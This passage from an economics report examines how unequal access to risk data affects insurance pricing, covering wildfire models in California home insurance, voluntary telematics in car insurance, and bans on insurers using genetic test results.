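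The model may also explain why so few insurers bought the data. A licence for a leading wildfire model costs millions of dollars a year, and a large insurer can spread that cost over more policies. The data become more valuable as market share grows only if switching insurers is expensive compared with the average loss.

### Other explanations for the steep prices

The insurers alone have the customer lists that could show how large the winner's curse is, so the researchers simulated which insurer covers which house. Only about 8% of Californian owners a year cancelled their own policies, which suggests that most rarely shop around. When the researchers assumed that an owner would switch insurers only to save at least $500, the gap for Allstate fell from about 50% to about 20%.

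The results could also depend on the fire model. The benchmark comes from CoreLogic's wildfire model, which State Farm uses to set its prices, along with one from Verisk. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis with public estimates from the US Forest Service, which says its data are not meant for judging individual homes. Allstate's and Nationwide's prices again rose more than three times as steeply as State Farm's, and the gap in expected losses for Allstate grew from 38% to 65%.

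Capital costs seem too small to explain the difference. Even for an insurer without hurricane business to balance its fire losses, the researchers' formula gives a capital charge of $0.48 per extra dollar of expected loss, so a fair price would rise by $1.48, not $2.17 or more. State Farm and Allstate also had similar ratios of claims to premiums in 2022, and each wrote about 4% of its premiums in Florida that year.

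Caution about unknown odds is harder to rule out as an explanation. The underwriters whom Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed charged much more when they were unsure of a probability. Boomhower and colleagues reply that, for such caution to explain the higher prices, insurers with coarse models would have to dislike uncertainty far more than State Farm does. But an insurer without a detailed fire model may just face more uncertainty. Boomhower and colleagues grant that this caution may be hard to separate from the fear of winning the wrong customers, since that fear can also lead an insurer to add a margin for doubt. Either way, the insurer charges more because it lacks data.

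Costs outside California have also pushed premiums up. In *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, Keys and Mulder (2024) used 74 million premiums from US mortgage records between 2014 and 2024 and found that the effect of disaster risk on premiums doubled. They attribute part of the increase to investors around the world demanding more for bearing catastrophe risk. This helps explain why prices rose in dangerous places everywhere, but not why Allstate and State Farm charged such different prices for the same Californian house.

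### State Farm stops selling

Poor data were not the only obstacle to insuring California homes against wildfire. In May 2023 State Farm, the insurer with the best data, stopped taking new applications for home insurance in the state, citing construction costs, its growing exposure to catastrophes and the price of reinsurance.

The state's rules explain this decision better than the winner's curse, which hurt State Farm's rivals rather than State Farm. The researchers measured how steeply State Farm's prices rose with wildfire risk. They could not tell whether its prices as a whole covered its costs, because a home policy also pays for other losses, such as burst pipes and liability claims. Prices can rise correctly with risk and still be too low overall. The rules tied overall rates to past claims, so an insurer with a good model would have known sooner than its rivals if its rates were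 too low.

State Farm's withdrawal also worsened the effects of the winner's curse on house buyers. While State Farm was selling, the owner of a safe house in a high-score area could go there if Allstate refused cover or charged too much. After May 2023, new buyers had to choose among the remaining insurers. Several of the large ones had priced or closed their high-risk classes on the assumption that a better-informed rival would take the safer homes.

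### The FAIR Plan

Property owners whom ordinary insurers turn away can buy basic fire cover from the California FAIR Plan, the state's property insurer of last resort. Private insurers share the plan's profits and losses in proportion to their share of the state market, so an insurer that avoids fire-prone areas still bears some of the losses there.

In 2020 the FAIR Plan had 2.5% of the state's home insurance, but 20.4% in the riskiest fifth of zip codes, where it was larger than any private insurer. It passed 600,000 policies in 2025. The Los Angeles fires that January led to more than $4 billion in claims on the plan, which had to collect $1 billion from insurers. The insurers could pass over half of that on to their own policyholders, so California pools part of its wildfire risk after the loss by charging people who never bought from the plan. *Luxury Homes Are Raising Risks for California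 FAIR Plan* (Woody, 2026) reports that the plan's exposure is growing in Malibu, Beverly Hills and Bel Air, so some of the shared risk comes from expensive homes.

By September 2026 the FAIR Plan and surplus lines insurers together had 15% of California's home insurance market (Rosanes, 2026, *California's homeowners insurance market is now 15% nonstandard*). The 2020 figure leaves out surplus lines, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the share has clearly grown.

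### California at the end of 2026

California changed its rules under Ricardo Lara, the outgoing insurance commissioner, to let insurers use catastrophe models and reinsurance costs to justify their overall rates. In return, insurers commit to writing more policies in areas with high wildfire risk. The change removes the rule that made it hard for a well-informed insurer to charge for fires worse than those of the past. It could also narrow the information gap between insurers, if those that priced by zip code or risk score adopt detailed models for their new filings.

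The first results are encouraging but small. In October 2026 the FAIR Plan lost a net 4,951 residential policies, its first monthly fall on record, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). That is less than 1% of its policies. The insurance department partly credited its reforms. A new filing by Farmers, the second-largest home insurer, took effect on September 15, and filings by Allstate and Liberty Mutual were still under review. Toth (2026), in *Viewpoint*, sees insurers returning for the first time in three years, though Toth runs ZestyAI, which sells insurers property risk models.

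The FAIR Plan also raised its rates by an average of 29.1% that October, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%* (2026). Some of the 17,492 policies that left the plan that month may have ended because of the price rather than because a private insurer offered something better. The monthly count doesn't show where those owners moved their cover or whether any went without it.

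A public fire model would come closest to the remedy in Boomhower and colleagues' equilibrium model. Florida already has a public hurricane model, and the law firm McDermott, in *Canaries and coal mines, US insurers and climate change*, expects more states to build their own. In 2025 California passed a law to help universities in the state develop a public wildfire model. McDermott expects regulators to use such models mainly to check insurers' filings. To reduce the winner's curse, small insurers would also need to price with them. The models would therefore need detail for each house or grid cell, and insurers would need a way to get the resulting prices approved at reasonable cost.

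Jane Kim, who won the election for commissioner in November, plans to review Lara's reforms and has proposed a more radical change, a public wildfire programme that every homeowner would have to join (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*). Premiums would depend partly on the home's fire risk and partly on its rebuilding cost, and private insurers would still cover other risks such as theft and burst pipes.

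Under such a programme no rival could take the safer homes, so the winner's curse would disappear from wildfire cover, and nobody could be refused. High-risk owners would probably still pay high premiums, as ABC News' *New California insurance commissioner has a bold plan for state-run wildfire insurance* (2026) points out. Kim estimates that $3 billion to $6 billion of the $18 billion that Californians pay for home insurance each year would go into the public fund. Insurers and consumer groups have asked who would pay to start it. The plan also needs the support of the legislature and the governor.

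## When customers withhold data: telematics in car insurance

An insurer can buy a map that rates every house in a fire zone without asking the owners, but it usually needs a driver's consent to record their driving through telematics, and many drivers refuse. The worry is that insurers will take a refusal as a sign of bad driving, and that premiums for drivers who refuse will rise until hardly anyone can afford to do so.

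### The unravelling argument

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument showing when this would happen, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and decide how much to tell buyers. The argument applies to anyone who can reveal a good result and withhold a bad one, including people who have taken a gene test.

Suppose there are four equal-sized groups of drivers, with expected losses of $200, $400, $600 and $800 a year. Drivers know their own group, but insurers don't. Ignoring loadings, a single price for everybody would be $500. If a free device can prove which group a driver belongs to, the $200 drivers use it because it saves them $300. The average cost of the remaining drivers is then $600, so the $400 drivers use it too. That raises the average to $700, and the $600 drivers follow. Only the $800 drivers remain, and they pay $800, the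 same as if they had used the device. Insurers therefore learn every driver's risk even though sharing data is voluntary.

In general, a driver with expected loss c discloses when

c + k < P,

where k is what the bother of disclosing is worth to the driver in dollars, and P is the average expected loss of the drivers who stay silent. If k is zero, anyone cheaper than the pool's average gains by leaving. A pool of unlike drivers always has such members, so the process runs to the end.

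Disclosure stops spreading if k, drivers' dislike of monitoring, is large enough. Suppose monitoring bothers every driver as much as losing $250. The $200 drivers still disclose, because a total of $450 is better than the pool price of $500, and the price for the others rises to $600. The $400 drivers would bear a total of $650 if they disclosed, so they stay in the pool and its price settles at $600. To avoid monitoring, they pay $200 more than they cost to insure.

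The pool could also settle at a higher price. If the $400 drivers had disclosed their data too, the remaining silent drivers would pay $700. The $400 drivers would then have no reason to return to the pool, since $650 is less than $700. The price of refusing to share data can therefore depend on what drivers expect each other to do.

With the pool at $600, the best drivers are $50 better off than before and everyone else is $100 worse off. The average loss across the four groups is $62.50, because a quarter of the drivers each bear $250 of bother from being monitored. Monitoring prevents no accidents in this example, so it only moves accident costs between drivers.

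The process goes further when k is smaller. If k were $150, the $400 drivers would leave the pool too. Below $100 the pool would unravel completely, and above $300 nobody would disclose.

### A million drivers, 2012 to 2016

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses an insurer's records to examine which of these outcomes a real market resembles. An unnamed American car insurer gave the researchers data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, a period in which it introduced the industry's first major monitoring programme. The researchers added about 50 million quotes, covering the prices its main competitors would have offered the same drivers.

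The insurer offered monitoring once, to new customers. Those who accepted got an average discount of 4.6% on their first six months and a device to plug into the car. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking for up to about five months. The insurer then converted the record into a score, which it used to adjust later premiums. It told customers the average and range of possible adjustments, but not exactly how their driving would affect the price.

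Between 10% and 20% of the customers finished the programme. In the six months after the device was removed, they had 22% fewer claims than unmonitored customers. Among them, the fifth with the best scores had about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst had about 40% more. So the volunteers were safer on average, as the unravelling argument predicts, but many bad drivers volunteered too, perhaps because they didn't know how they would score.

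The score matters because claims are rare. The average customer made a liability claim about once in ten years, so insurers learn little about a driver from six months without one. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the next six months, and the estimate hardly changed when Jin and Vasserman accounted for past claims.

People also drove better while the device was in the car. The researchers compared the same drivers during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change in claims among customers who were never monitored. Claims were 23% lower in the half-year with monitoring. The device typically ran for 142 days of that period, which implies a reduction of about 30% if it had run throughout. The improvement ended when monitoring stopped. Better driving accounts for 64% of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored customers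 in the first six months, and the rest comes from safer drivers choosing to join. Drivers who refused monitoring might have improved less under it.

About 27% of the drivers who started the programme didn't finish. Nearly all of them dropped out in the first two months, when the insurer showed them their projected discount and let them leave without penalty. Quitting because of a poor projection is the kind of withholding that Grossman and Milgrom described. But the drivers who quit had 4% fewer claims than those who had never joined, so an insurer would have been wrong to treat quitting as proof of bad driving.

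### Why the price of refusing did not rise

Customers who declined monitoring paid the same base price as those who joined, and the same as customers had paid before the programme began. According to Jin and Vasserman, the insurer did not raise prices for them mainly because some state regulators disliked any price increase. But their model of how customers choose insurers, cover and monitoring suggests that a large surcharge would not have been profitable anyway, because of customers' dislike of monitoring, the cost of switching insurers, and competition.

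The model estimates the average customer's dislike of being monitored at $93, about 12% of a year's liability premium. This includes privacy, the effort of careful driving and the hassle of deciding. A dislike of that size would not have prevented full unravelling in the four-group example, where the device reveals gaps of $200 between groups, but the real programme offered much smaller savings. Monitored drivers received average discounts of 4.6% in the first half-year and 7% in the second. On the average six-month liability premium of $380, those discounts total about $44, which for most people is too little to outweigh their dislike of being monitored.

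This comparison stops after a year because the model assumes that customers look only one year ahead. The discount lasted longer, so customers who considered later years and still declined must have valued avoiding monitoring at more than $93. The researchers also found that safer drivers minded monitoring less. A refusal therefore gives some information about risk, but it mostly reflects a distaste that safe and unsafe drivers share.

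Customers' reluctance to switch insurers kept the programme small in the market as a whole. The average customer passed up about $284 a year in savings by not moving to a cheaper rival. To join the programme, a safe driver insured elsewhere would have had to expect a gain that outweighed both this reluctance and the dislike of monitoring. In the three states the researchers modelled, monitored drivers made up about 3% of the market, so the rivals' risk pools barely changed.

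The insurer's own pool changed little. Suppose 15% of customers leave the ordinary pool for monitoring and each costs 22% less than those who stay. The average cost in the ordinary pool is then 1/(1 − 0.15 × 0.22), or about 1.034, times the old average, a rise of 3.4%. The rise is about 2% if 10% of customers leave and about 5% if 20% leave. If half left and the gap stayed the same, it would be about 12%.

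Competition limited how much extra the insurer could charge drivers who refused monitoring. Car liability insurance is compulsory, so an insurer without rivals could have used a large surcharge to push everybody into monitoring. This insurer would have lost customers to rivals that sold cover without a device. Jin and Vasserman calculated that the most profitable pricing would have combined a surcharge on unmonitored drivers of only 2.7%, or about $10 on a six-month liability premium, with a 22.1% discount for joining, nearly five times the actual discount. An insurer that wants driving data in such a market does better to rely on discounts than on surcharges.

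The 2.7% figure is better evidence of what competition allows than the actual surcharge of zero, which regulators influenced. However, the 2.7% comes from a model that holds rivals' prices fixed.

### Gains for the insurer, losses for its rivals

Jin and Vasserman also compared the market with a simulated one that had no monitoring. Averaged over all drivers, customers gained $11.60 a year and the insurer gained $7.90. Its rivals lost $6.20 because safer drivers left them, so the total gain was $13.30, or 1.7% of premiums. Without the improvement in driving, the total gain would have been $4.80. The simulation assumes that the price for unmonitored drivers stays the same, so it could not have found any harm to them.

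The rivals' loss is a mild form of the winner's curse in California home insurance. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), an NBER summary of the research, explains that because only one insurer knew the scores, that insurer could undercut its competitors for safe drivers and still earn a larger margin on them. In the wildfire model, the remedy was to let more insurers see the data. Jin and Vasserman tested the same remedy for telematics by simulating a rule that would make the insurer share its scores with rivals.

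| | Actual programme | Insurer's most profitable prices | Scores shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Change in customers' welfare, per driver per year | – | +$4.70 | +$2.20 |
| Change in total welfare, per driver per year | – | +$8.40 | +$2.90 |

Sharing the scores leaves customers better off than under the actual programme but worse off than under the insurer's most profitable prices. This is because a driving score, unlike a wildfire map, exists only if an insurer persuades somebody to be monitored. If rivals can use the score to lure safe drivers away, the insurer has less reason to pay for it. The researchers suggest something like a patent, which would let the insurer keep the data to itself for a short time before having to share them.

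These results come from an early programme at one insurer, which offered customers a single short trial. In 2014 monitored policies made up less than 4% of the US market, and no competitor offered monitoring in the three modelled states until the second half of 2016. A driver who refused could go to almost any other insurer, and that insurer would infer nothing from the refusal. Jin and Vasserman deliberately avoid predicting what would happen if far more people were monitored. That case matters most for the unravelling argument, because an insurer whose rivals all monitor their safe customers would have to assume that new unmonitored customers are worse than average.

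### Discounts and surcharges since then

DeLong (2025) reports in *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance*, a Consumer Federation of America article, that all of the largest US car insurers had telematics programmes by August 2025. DeLong adds that online quotes may include telematics by default and that advertised discounts are maximums. A default matters to the unravelling argument because drivers must then make an effort to decline rather than to join.

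The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) has the best public count. It covers 18 insurers with 80.9% of the state's market, of which 16 had programmes. The share of their policies enrolled rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 13.2% in 2023, or about 304,000 policies. Enrolment is far higher than in the mid-2010s but still much too low for refusing to be unusual. If monitored drivers were again 22% cheaper to insure than the others, the average cost of insuring the others would be about 3% higher than the average for all drivers.

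Monitoring in Maryland can raise a premium as well as lower it. The regulator counted what the telematics score did to premiums at renewal in 2023:

| Effect of the telematics score at renewal | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Premium raised | 62,233 | 23.6% |
| Premium lowered | 82,170 | 31.2% |
| No change | about 119,300 | 45.2% |

The regulator concluded that a customer who enrolled had only about a 31% chance of a lower premium. That is probably too low, because many people who enrolled in 2023 did not come up for renewal until 2024, and the report counts their premiums as unchanged. Among the policies whose price did change, 57% became cheaper. But the figures exclude people who cancelled or left their programme during the year, some of whom may have left because of a bad score.

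Some of the increases may be the end of an introductory offer. Under the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Notice Requirements for Premium Increases*, an insurer that reduces or removes a discount has raised the premium and must give 45 days' notice. That rule would cover a driver who gets a discount for joining and then a smaller one for an average score, even if the driver still pays less than if they had never joined.

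The counts don't show how much money was involved. A 30% increase for a quarter of drivers would matter far more than a 2% increase. In November 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked Maryland to collect the average size of the increases for its next report.

The insurer Jin and Vasserman studied rarely surcharged the drivers it monitored, because those with poor scores were quick to leave for a competitor. Maryland's insurers surcharge more often, which has two effects on drivers who refuse monitoring. If poor scorers pay more, an insurer can fund the discounts for good scorers without charging refusers extra. The risk of a surcharge also gives safe but risk-averse drivers a good reason to refuse, so a refusal is weaker evidence of bad driving.

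When only some of the drivers on a policy agree to monitoring, most Maryland insurers give the others a neutral score and average it with the rest. This matches the assumption behind credibility weighting, that an insurer learns nothing about the risk from a missing record. But the Maryland report gives no premiums for customers who declined telematics altogether, so we can't tell from it whether refusing costs more than it used to.

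Some car insurers no longer let customers refuse telematics. Maryland law bars insurers from making telematics a condition of car insurance, with a few exceptions. In testimony on a telematics bill in February, the Maryland Insurance Administration (2026) said that prominent car manufacturers and several small technology-based insurers do require it. The bill would have ended the practice. The regulator took no position on that part, noting that customers might then have fewer telematics products to choose from. Drivers who decline can still buy insurance from other companies, so refusing limits their choice but does not make them uninsurable. That would change only if most insurers adopted the same condition.

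Most drivers may still be refusing telematics. *Maryland insurance commissioner expresses support for telematics bill*, in Insurance Business, reports that a Maryland senator who had declined telematics himself cited a Consumer Federation of America finding that 60% of US policyholders decline it over privacy. The figure is second-hand, but if it is even roughly right, refusers are too large and mixed a group for insurers to assume they are all high-risk.

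### Driving data that nobody volunteered

The unravelling argument assumes that drivers decide whether to disclose. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that General Motors and other car makers had been passing records from internet-connected cars to data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. A Chevrolet Bolt driver whose premium had risen by 21% asked the broker LexisNexis for his file and received details of 640 trips. The records covered start and end times, distance, speed, hard braking and sharp acceleration, according to Smartcar (2024), which sells software that connects apps to cars. Owners had given no clear consent to the sale, and many did not know that insurers could see the data.

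Texas sued General Motors that August. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a settlement that would bar the company for five years from giving drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. The same month Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, alleging that Arity had paid developers to build tracking software into ordinary phone apps and had gathered data on more than 45 million people.

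When insurers buy driving data from brokers, the driver does nothing, so the bother that held the pool together in the four-group example disappears. Any insurer can buy the same file, so none has the advantage that the insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study had, and a safe driver gets competing offers. Insurers also have no reason to pay drivers for data they already have.

The data can also be wrong. Maryland's insurers report that an app may record a trip on which the policyholder was only a passenger, and that the customer often has a limited number of days to correct it. People who don't know that a file exists can't correct it. Brokered data doesn't cover drivers with older cars, and an insurer can't infer from that gap that they refused to share data. If owners of connected cars with good records get discounts, owners of older cars may pay more without having chosen whether to share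 their data.

The court cases concern consent and leave insurers free to use driving data that customers agree to share. Some states have gone further and restricted the sale of location and other sensitive data. California's legislature passed a bill to do the same, but the governor vetoed it, saying its "categorical ban" went too far, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

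### California's AB 311

California is the only US state that does not let car insurers base prices on driving data, according to Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026). Under the state's limits on rating factors, an insurer judges a driver's safety from the official motor vehicle record, which lists traffic convictions and crashes that were mainly the driver's fault. Most drivers have little on it, so a careful driver and a reckless but lucky one can have the same record.

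AB 311, a bill by Assemblymember Tina McKinnor, would have let drivers choose telematics as another way to establish their driving record. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026), an insurer would have needed written consent and could not have forced anyone to take part. It would have had to delete the driving data once it had set a rating, and within six months at the latest. In Maryland, many insurers keep such data for 5 to 25 years.

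Supporters argued that a motor vehicle record depends on where the police are. The bill cites a 2022 study which found that speeding measured by telematics was unrelated to a neighbourhood's racial or ethnic make-up, but that drivers in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents were stopped more often for the same speeding. Telematics might also have given the lowest premiums to drivers with poor records who improved their driving, according to Darmiento (2026), in *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies*.

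The state's insurance department opposed the bill, saying insurers might escape responsibility for privacy violations by outside telematics companies that the department does not oversee. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that scores are private, although California law requires everything that goes into a rate to be public. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wanted insurers to test their scores for unfair discrimination and disclose how the algorithms work.

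On August 13, 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back, which ended its chances for the year. The two-year session has now ended, so supporters would need a new bill. Senator Roger Niello, vice chair of the insurance committee, thought the likely reason was money, since the department had estimated that supervising the programmes would cost $2 million to $4 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the road safety group Streets Are For Everyone, said it did not know what had happened. Jane Kim, then a candidate for insurance commissioner, told Capitol Weekly that she was sceptical and that the industry would struggle to overcome concerns about data collection.

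The safety case for telematics is serious. A 2023 article in the Journal of Legal Analysis concluded that its social benefits "dramatically outweigh" the loss of privacy, according to InsuranceNewsNet's summary, *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings*. The 30% fall in claims that Jin and Vasserman found points in the same direction, but it is a poor basis for a statewide estimate because the drivers were volunteers and the fall lasted only while the device was in the car.

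A rule against penalising drivers who refuse to share their data, like the one in AB 311, would also protect them less than it appears to. In the four-group example, their price rises from $500 to $600 without any penalty, only because the drivers who cost least to insure have left the group and the rest cost $600 on average. To hold the price at $500, a regulator would have to limit the discount for drivers who share their data, which would also weaken their reason to share it.

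## When customers know more than insurers may ask: genetic information

Many countries forbid insurers to ask for genetic test results, so the law itself makes insurers data-poor, whereas an insurer is free to ask for telematics data even if the driver refuses. A woman may know that she carries a BRCA1 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, while her life insurer has to price her policy without that information. She then knows more about her risk than the insurer does, unlike in California's wildfire market, where the insurers with good maps probably knew more than the homeowners.

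### The argument that a ban makes cover unravel

The argument against these bans has five premises:

1. Many people take genetic tests.
2. The results predict claims better than the medical details that insurers may still use.
3. People with bad results buy more cover, or people with good results buy less.
4. Average claims rise, so insurers raise the price for everyone.
5. Healthier customers leave, which raises the price again until little or no cover remains.

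The first three premises determine how far the price rises. Suppose a fraction f of potential customers know that they have a high-risk result. They buy b times as much cover as other people, and each dollar of their cover costs the insurer r times as much in claims. If the insurer has to charge everybody the same, its break-even price is higher than the fair price for the other customers by a factor of

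(1 − f + f × b × r) / (1 − f + f × b).

If 1 person in 1,000 knows of such a result, buys twice as much cover and claims five times as much per unit of cover, the price rises by 0.8%. If 1 person in 20 does, the price rises by 38%. In the second case, the price would still rise by 20% if these people bought no more cover than anyone else (b = 1), because the ban makes other customers share the cost of high-risk people, as intended. Adverse selection accounts for the other 18 percentage points. The formula holds everyone else's purchases fixed, so it leaves out the fifth premise.

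### The rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers and employers from using genetic tests against people. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, according to *Genetic Counseling in Huntington's Disease*. Life insurers can read test results in an applicant's medical records, according to *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025). Florida extended protection to these three types of insurance for its residents in 2020.

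The United Kingdom relies on a voluntary code between the government and the insurers' trade association, which review it together every three years, according to RAND's *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure*. Canada passed a criminal law in 2017, and its Supreme Court upheld the law in 2020.

| Place | Insurance covered by the rule | What insurers may still use |
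|---|---|---|
| United States | Health | Test results in life, disability and long-term care insurance, unless a state forbids it |
| Florida | Health, life, disability and long-term care | Diagnosed conditions |
| United Kingdom | Life, critical illness and income protection | Diagnoses, family history, and Huntington's disease results for life cover above £500,000 |
| Canada | All types | Diagnoses, family history, and results that customers volunteer |
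| Australia | Life, disability and critical illness cover from life insurers | Diagnoses, family history, and volunteered results that do not harm the customer |

*Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) reports that Australia's ban took effect on October 8, 2026. Parliament passed it on April 1 to replace a 2019 industry agreement, which had let insurers ask for genetic test results when a customer wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover. An insurer that breaks the ban risks a penalty of up to A$1.65 million.

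Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) describes a broad Australian ban. An insurer may not ask whether applicants or their relatives have had, intend to have or have been advised to have a genetic test. It may not request a complete medical file that could contain a result, or refuse a claim because the customer did not disclose a result. It may still ask about a disease that a doctor has diagnosed, even if the doctor used a genetic test. The law requires a review after five years.

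If the ban encourages testing, as intended, it makes the first premise of the argument truer. It is unclear how many people had been avoiding tests because of insurance. Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024) describes a pilot that offered preventive DNA screening to adults under 41. Of the 7,642 people who registered but did not take part, 591 answered a survey, and 57% of those gave insurance as a reason. In studies cited by the actuaries' institute and the reinsurer Swiss Re, only 4% to 6% gave insurance as their main reason for declining a test. These figures can both be right, because a person can worry about insurance but decline mainly for another reason.

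### Huntington's disease and long-term care insurance

Huntington's disease is the clearest case for studying whether people act on a bad genetic test result. A single inherited mutation causes it. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and a carrier who lives long enough will develop the disease. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients die after about 20 years of growing disability. Many need years of nursing care, so long-term care insurance is very valuable to carriers.

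*Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) uses a study of about 1,000 Americans and Canadians with a close relative who had the disease. None had symptoms or had taken the genetic test when they enrolled. Interviewers returned about every nine months and asked about insurance, among other things. About a tenth of the participants later took a test on their own initiative. The researchers compared participants with people aged 65 or under in the Health and Retirement Study, the US survey that Hendren also used. The study appeared in a journal in 2010, but the figures here come from the working paper.

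| Group | Share with long-term care insurance |
|---|---|
| General population | 10% |
| At risk, not tested | About 25% |
| Tested, know that they carry the mutation | About 50% |

Carriers were also about 30 percentage points more likely to own the insurance than people who had tested negative. That comparison is the most convincing, because chance decides which children of an affected parent inherit the mutation. Ownership among carriers rose mainly after the test. But the researchers could infer the result for only 67 of the 91 people tested, from later symptoms or from what the participants said about their own chances.

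Oster and colleagues calculated that a typical customer gets back 82 cents for each dollar of premium, while a 40-year-old who knows she carries the Huntington's mutation gets back almost $4. Insurers in this market were not banned from asking about genetic risk. They asked whether applicants had been diagnosed with Huntington's disease, but the application forms that the researchers reviewed did not ask about family history, so healthy people with the mutation paid the ordinary price.

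Carriers are five times as likely to own cover (b = 5) and get back nearly five times as much per dollar (r = 4.8). Oster and colleagues estimated that even if everyone eligible for a relevant genetic test took it, only about 0.1% of people would learn that they were at high risk. With these figures, the formula gives a price rise of about 2%. If 3% of people learned that they were at high risk, the price would rise by about 51%.

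Oster and colleagues chose 3% because it is roughly where the insurer's behaviour changes in their model of a single insurer facing informed and uninformed customers. The insurer sells to both groups while the informed high-risk group is smaller than this, then abruptly switches to selling only to the high-risk group at a high price. Below the threshold, customers as a whole are better off if the insurer cannot see test results. Above it, letting the insurer see them would help low-risk customers, who could buy cover again, and would not hurt anyone else.

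In an American trial that told people whether they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, 16.7% of carriers changed their long-term care insurance within a year, compared with 1.9% of non-carriers. Evidence on other types of insurance is weaker, and the review that reports the trial, *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, records no difference for health, life or disability insurance. People seem most likely to change their insurance when it covers the specific risk the test predicts.

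Few people with a family history of Huntington's take the test (5% to 10% of those at risk, according to the working paper), which limits selection today. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey later found, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2011), that untested people were optimistic about their chances and planned their savings and work as if they did not have the disease.

### Premium models and the market so far

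Angus Macdonald, an actuarial scientist, and several co-authors have modelled how genetic bans affect premiums. Their models follow simulated people as they take tests, buy insurance, fall ill or die, and then calculate the price that covers all the claims. They mostly studied mutations in single genes or a handful of variants, and often concluded that genetic tests would cause little adverse selection. This is because few people carry these mutations, as in the formula, and because family history, which insurers may usually still ask about, also reveals much of the risk.

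Before Canada passed its law, the country's privacy commissioner asked two experts to model a ban. Both found that it would have a negligible medium-term effect on the insurance market, according to *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting*. In a 2016 report for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, Robert Howard reached the opposite conclusion for critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a customer is diagnosed with a listed disease. Howard also modelled rare mutations for six conditions and found high levels of adverse selection. Because so few people carry these mutations, such a result depends heavily on how much cover they can buy in the model.

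The Australian Treasury did a simpler calculation when it proposed the ban. Assuming that only Huntington's disease would cause serious adverse selection, it took the following steps:

1. Insurers make about 250,000 underwriting decisions a year, and 8.4 people in every 100,000 have the disease, which gives 21 applicants.
2. About 3% of cases have no family history that an insurer could ask about, which leaves 0.63 applicants a year.
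3. If each buys twice the median death cover of A$713,959, the claims come to about A$900,000 a year, or A$3.60 for each decision.

The estimate is rough. The 8.4 figure includes only people who already have a diagnosis, whereas the people able to exploit a ban are carriers who are still healthy, and there are probably about twice as many of them. The estimate also leaves out every other condition. On the other hand, it assumes that every such carrier has taken a test, and it doesn't subtract the premiums they would pay. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be A$36 per decision, which is small compared with the price of a policy lasting many years.

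Records from real applications also suggest a small effect. In 2022 Australian life insurers made more than 200,000 underwriting decisions, and applicants disclosed a genetic test in 1,674 of them. The test made no difference in 1,353 cases, helped the customer in 231 and hurt them in 90. The industry's own agreement limited when insurers could ask about tests, so the count misses people who had bad results and applied for smaller policies.

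No one has found an insurance market damaged by a ban on insurers using genetic information. The Treasury looked for evidence of harm in countries with similar restrictions and found none, and the insurers it consulted provided none. It also found no study of whether those bans had increased testing. Seven of nine Japanese insurance employees interviewed for *Japanese insurers’ attitudes toward adverse selection and genetic discrimination* did not think adverse selection had been a significant problem. These findings are good evidence about markets where few people have a useful test result, but much weaker evidence about markets where most people do.

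### What polygenic scores could change

Most common diseases depend on thousands of gene variants that each have a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries. Scientists estimate these effects by comparing the genes and health of 100,000 people or more, and the scores have improved as the studies have grown. Companies that sell home DNA tests now offer risk reports based on these scores, often for less than $150.

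Polygenic scores change the argument because everybody has one. Only a few people learn from a Huntington's test that they are at high risk, and the rest of the pool stays as it was. About half of all customers learn from a polygenic score that they are safer than average, which gives them a reason to buy less insurance.

Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér measured how much this could matter for critical illness insurance in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (2024, revised May 2026), using the genes and medical records of 446,570 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. For each of seven diseases, including breast cancer, prostate cancer and coronary artery disease, they predicted a person's risk of diagnosis by age 65 from age, weight, smoking, family history and other facts an insurer might use. They then selected the people an insurer would put in its standard class,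 whose predicted risk was within 25% of the average, and added the genetic scores that only customers would see.

A policy that pays $100,000 if a man develops prostate cancer by age 65 would cost about $5,200 for the whole term before loadings, because the average risk in the standard class is about 5.2%. With today's scores, a man at the 80th percentile of risk has a 7.7% chance of the disease, and men at or above his level of risk average about 11.8%. Hendren's implicit tax, the markup he would pay if the price had to cover that whole group, is therefore about 60%.

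Azevedo and colleagues also estimated how well scores might eventually predict risk. Their lower bound assumes that scores would predict as much as the common variants scientists already measure could explain. Their upper bound assumes that scores would capture everything that twin studies attribute to genes. At the lower bound, risk among men in the standard class would range from 0.4% at the 5th percentile to 16.5% at the 95th, and they would all face the same price.

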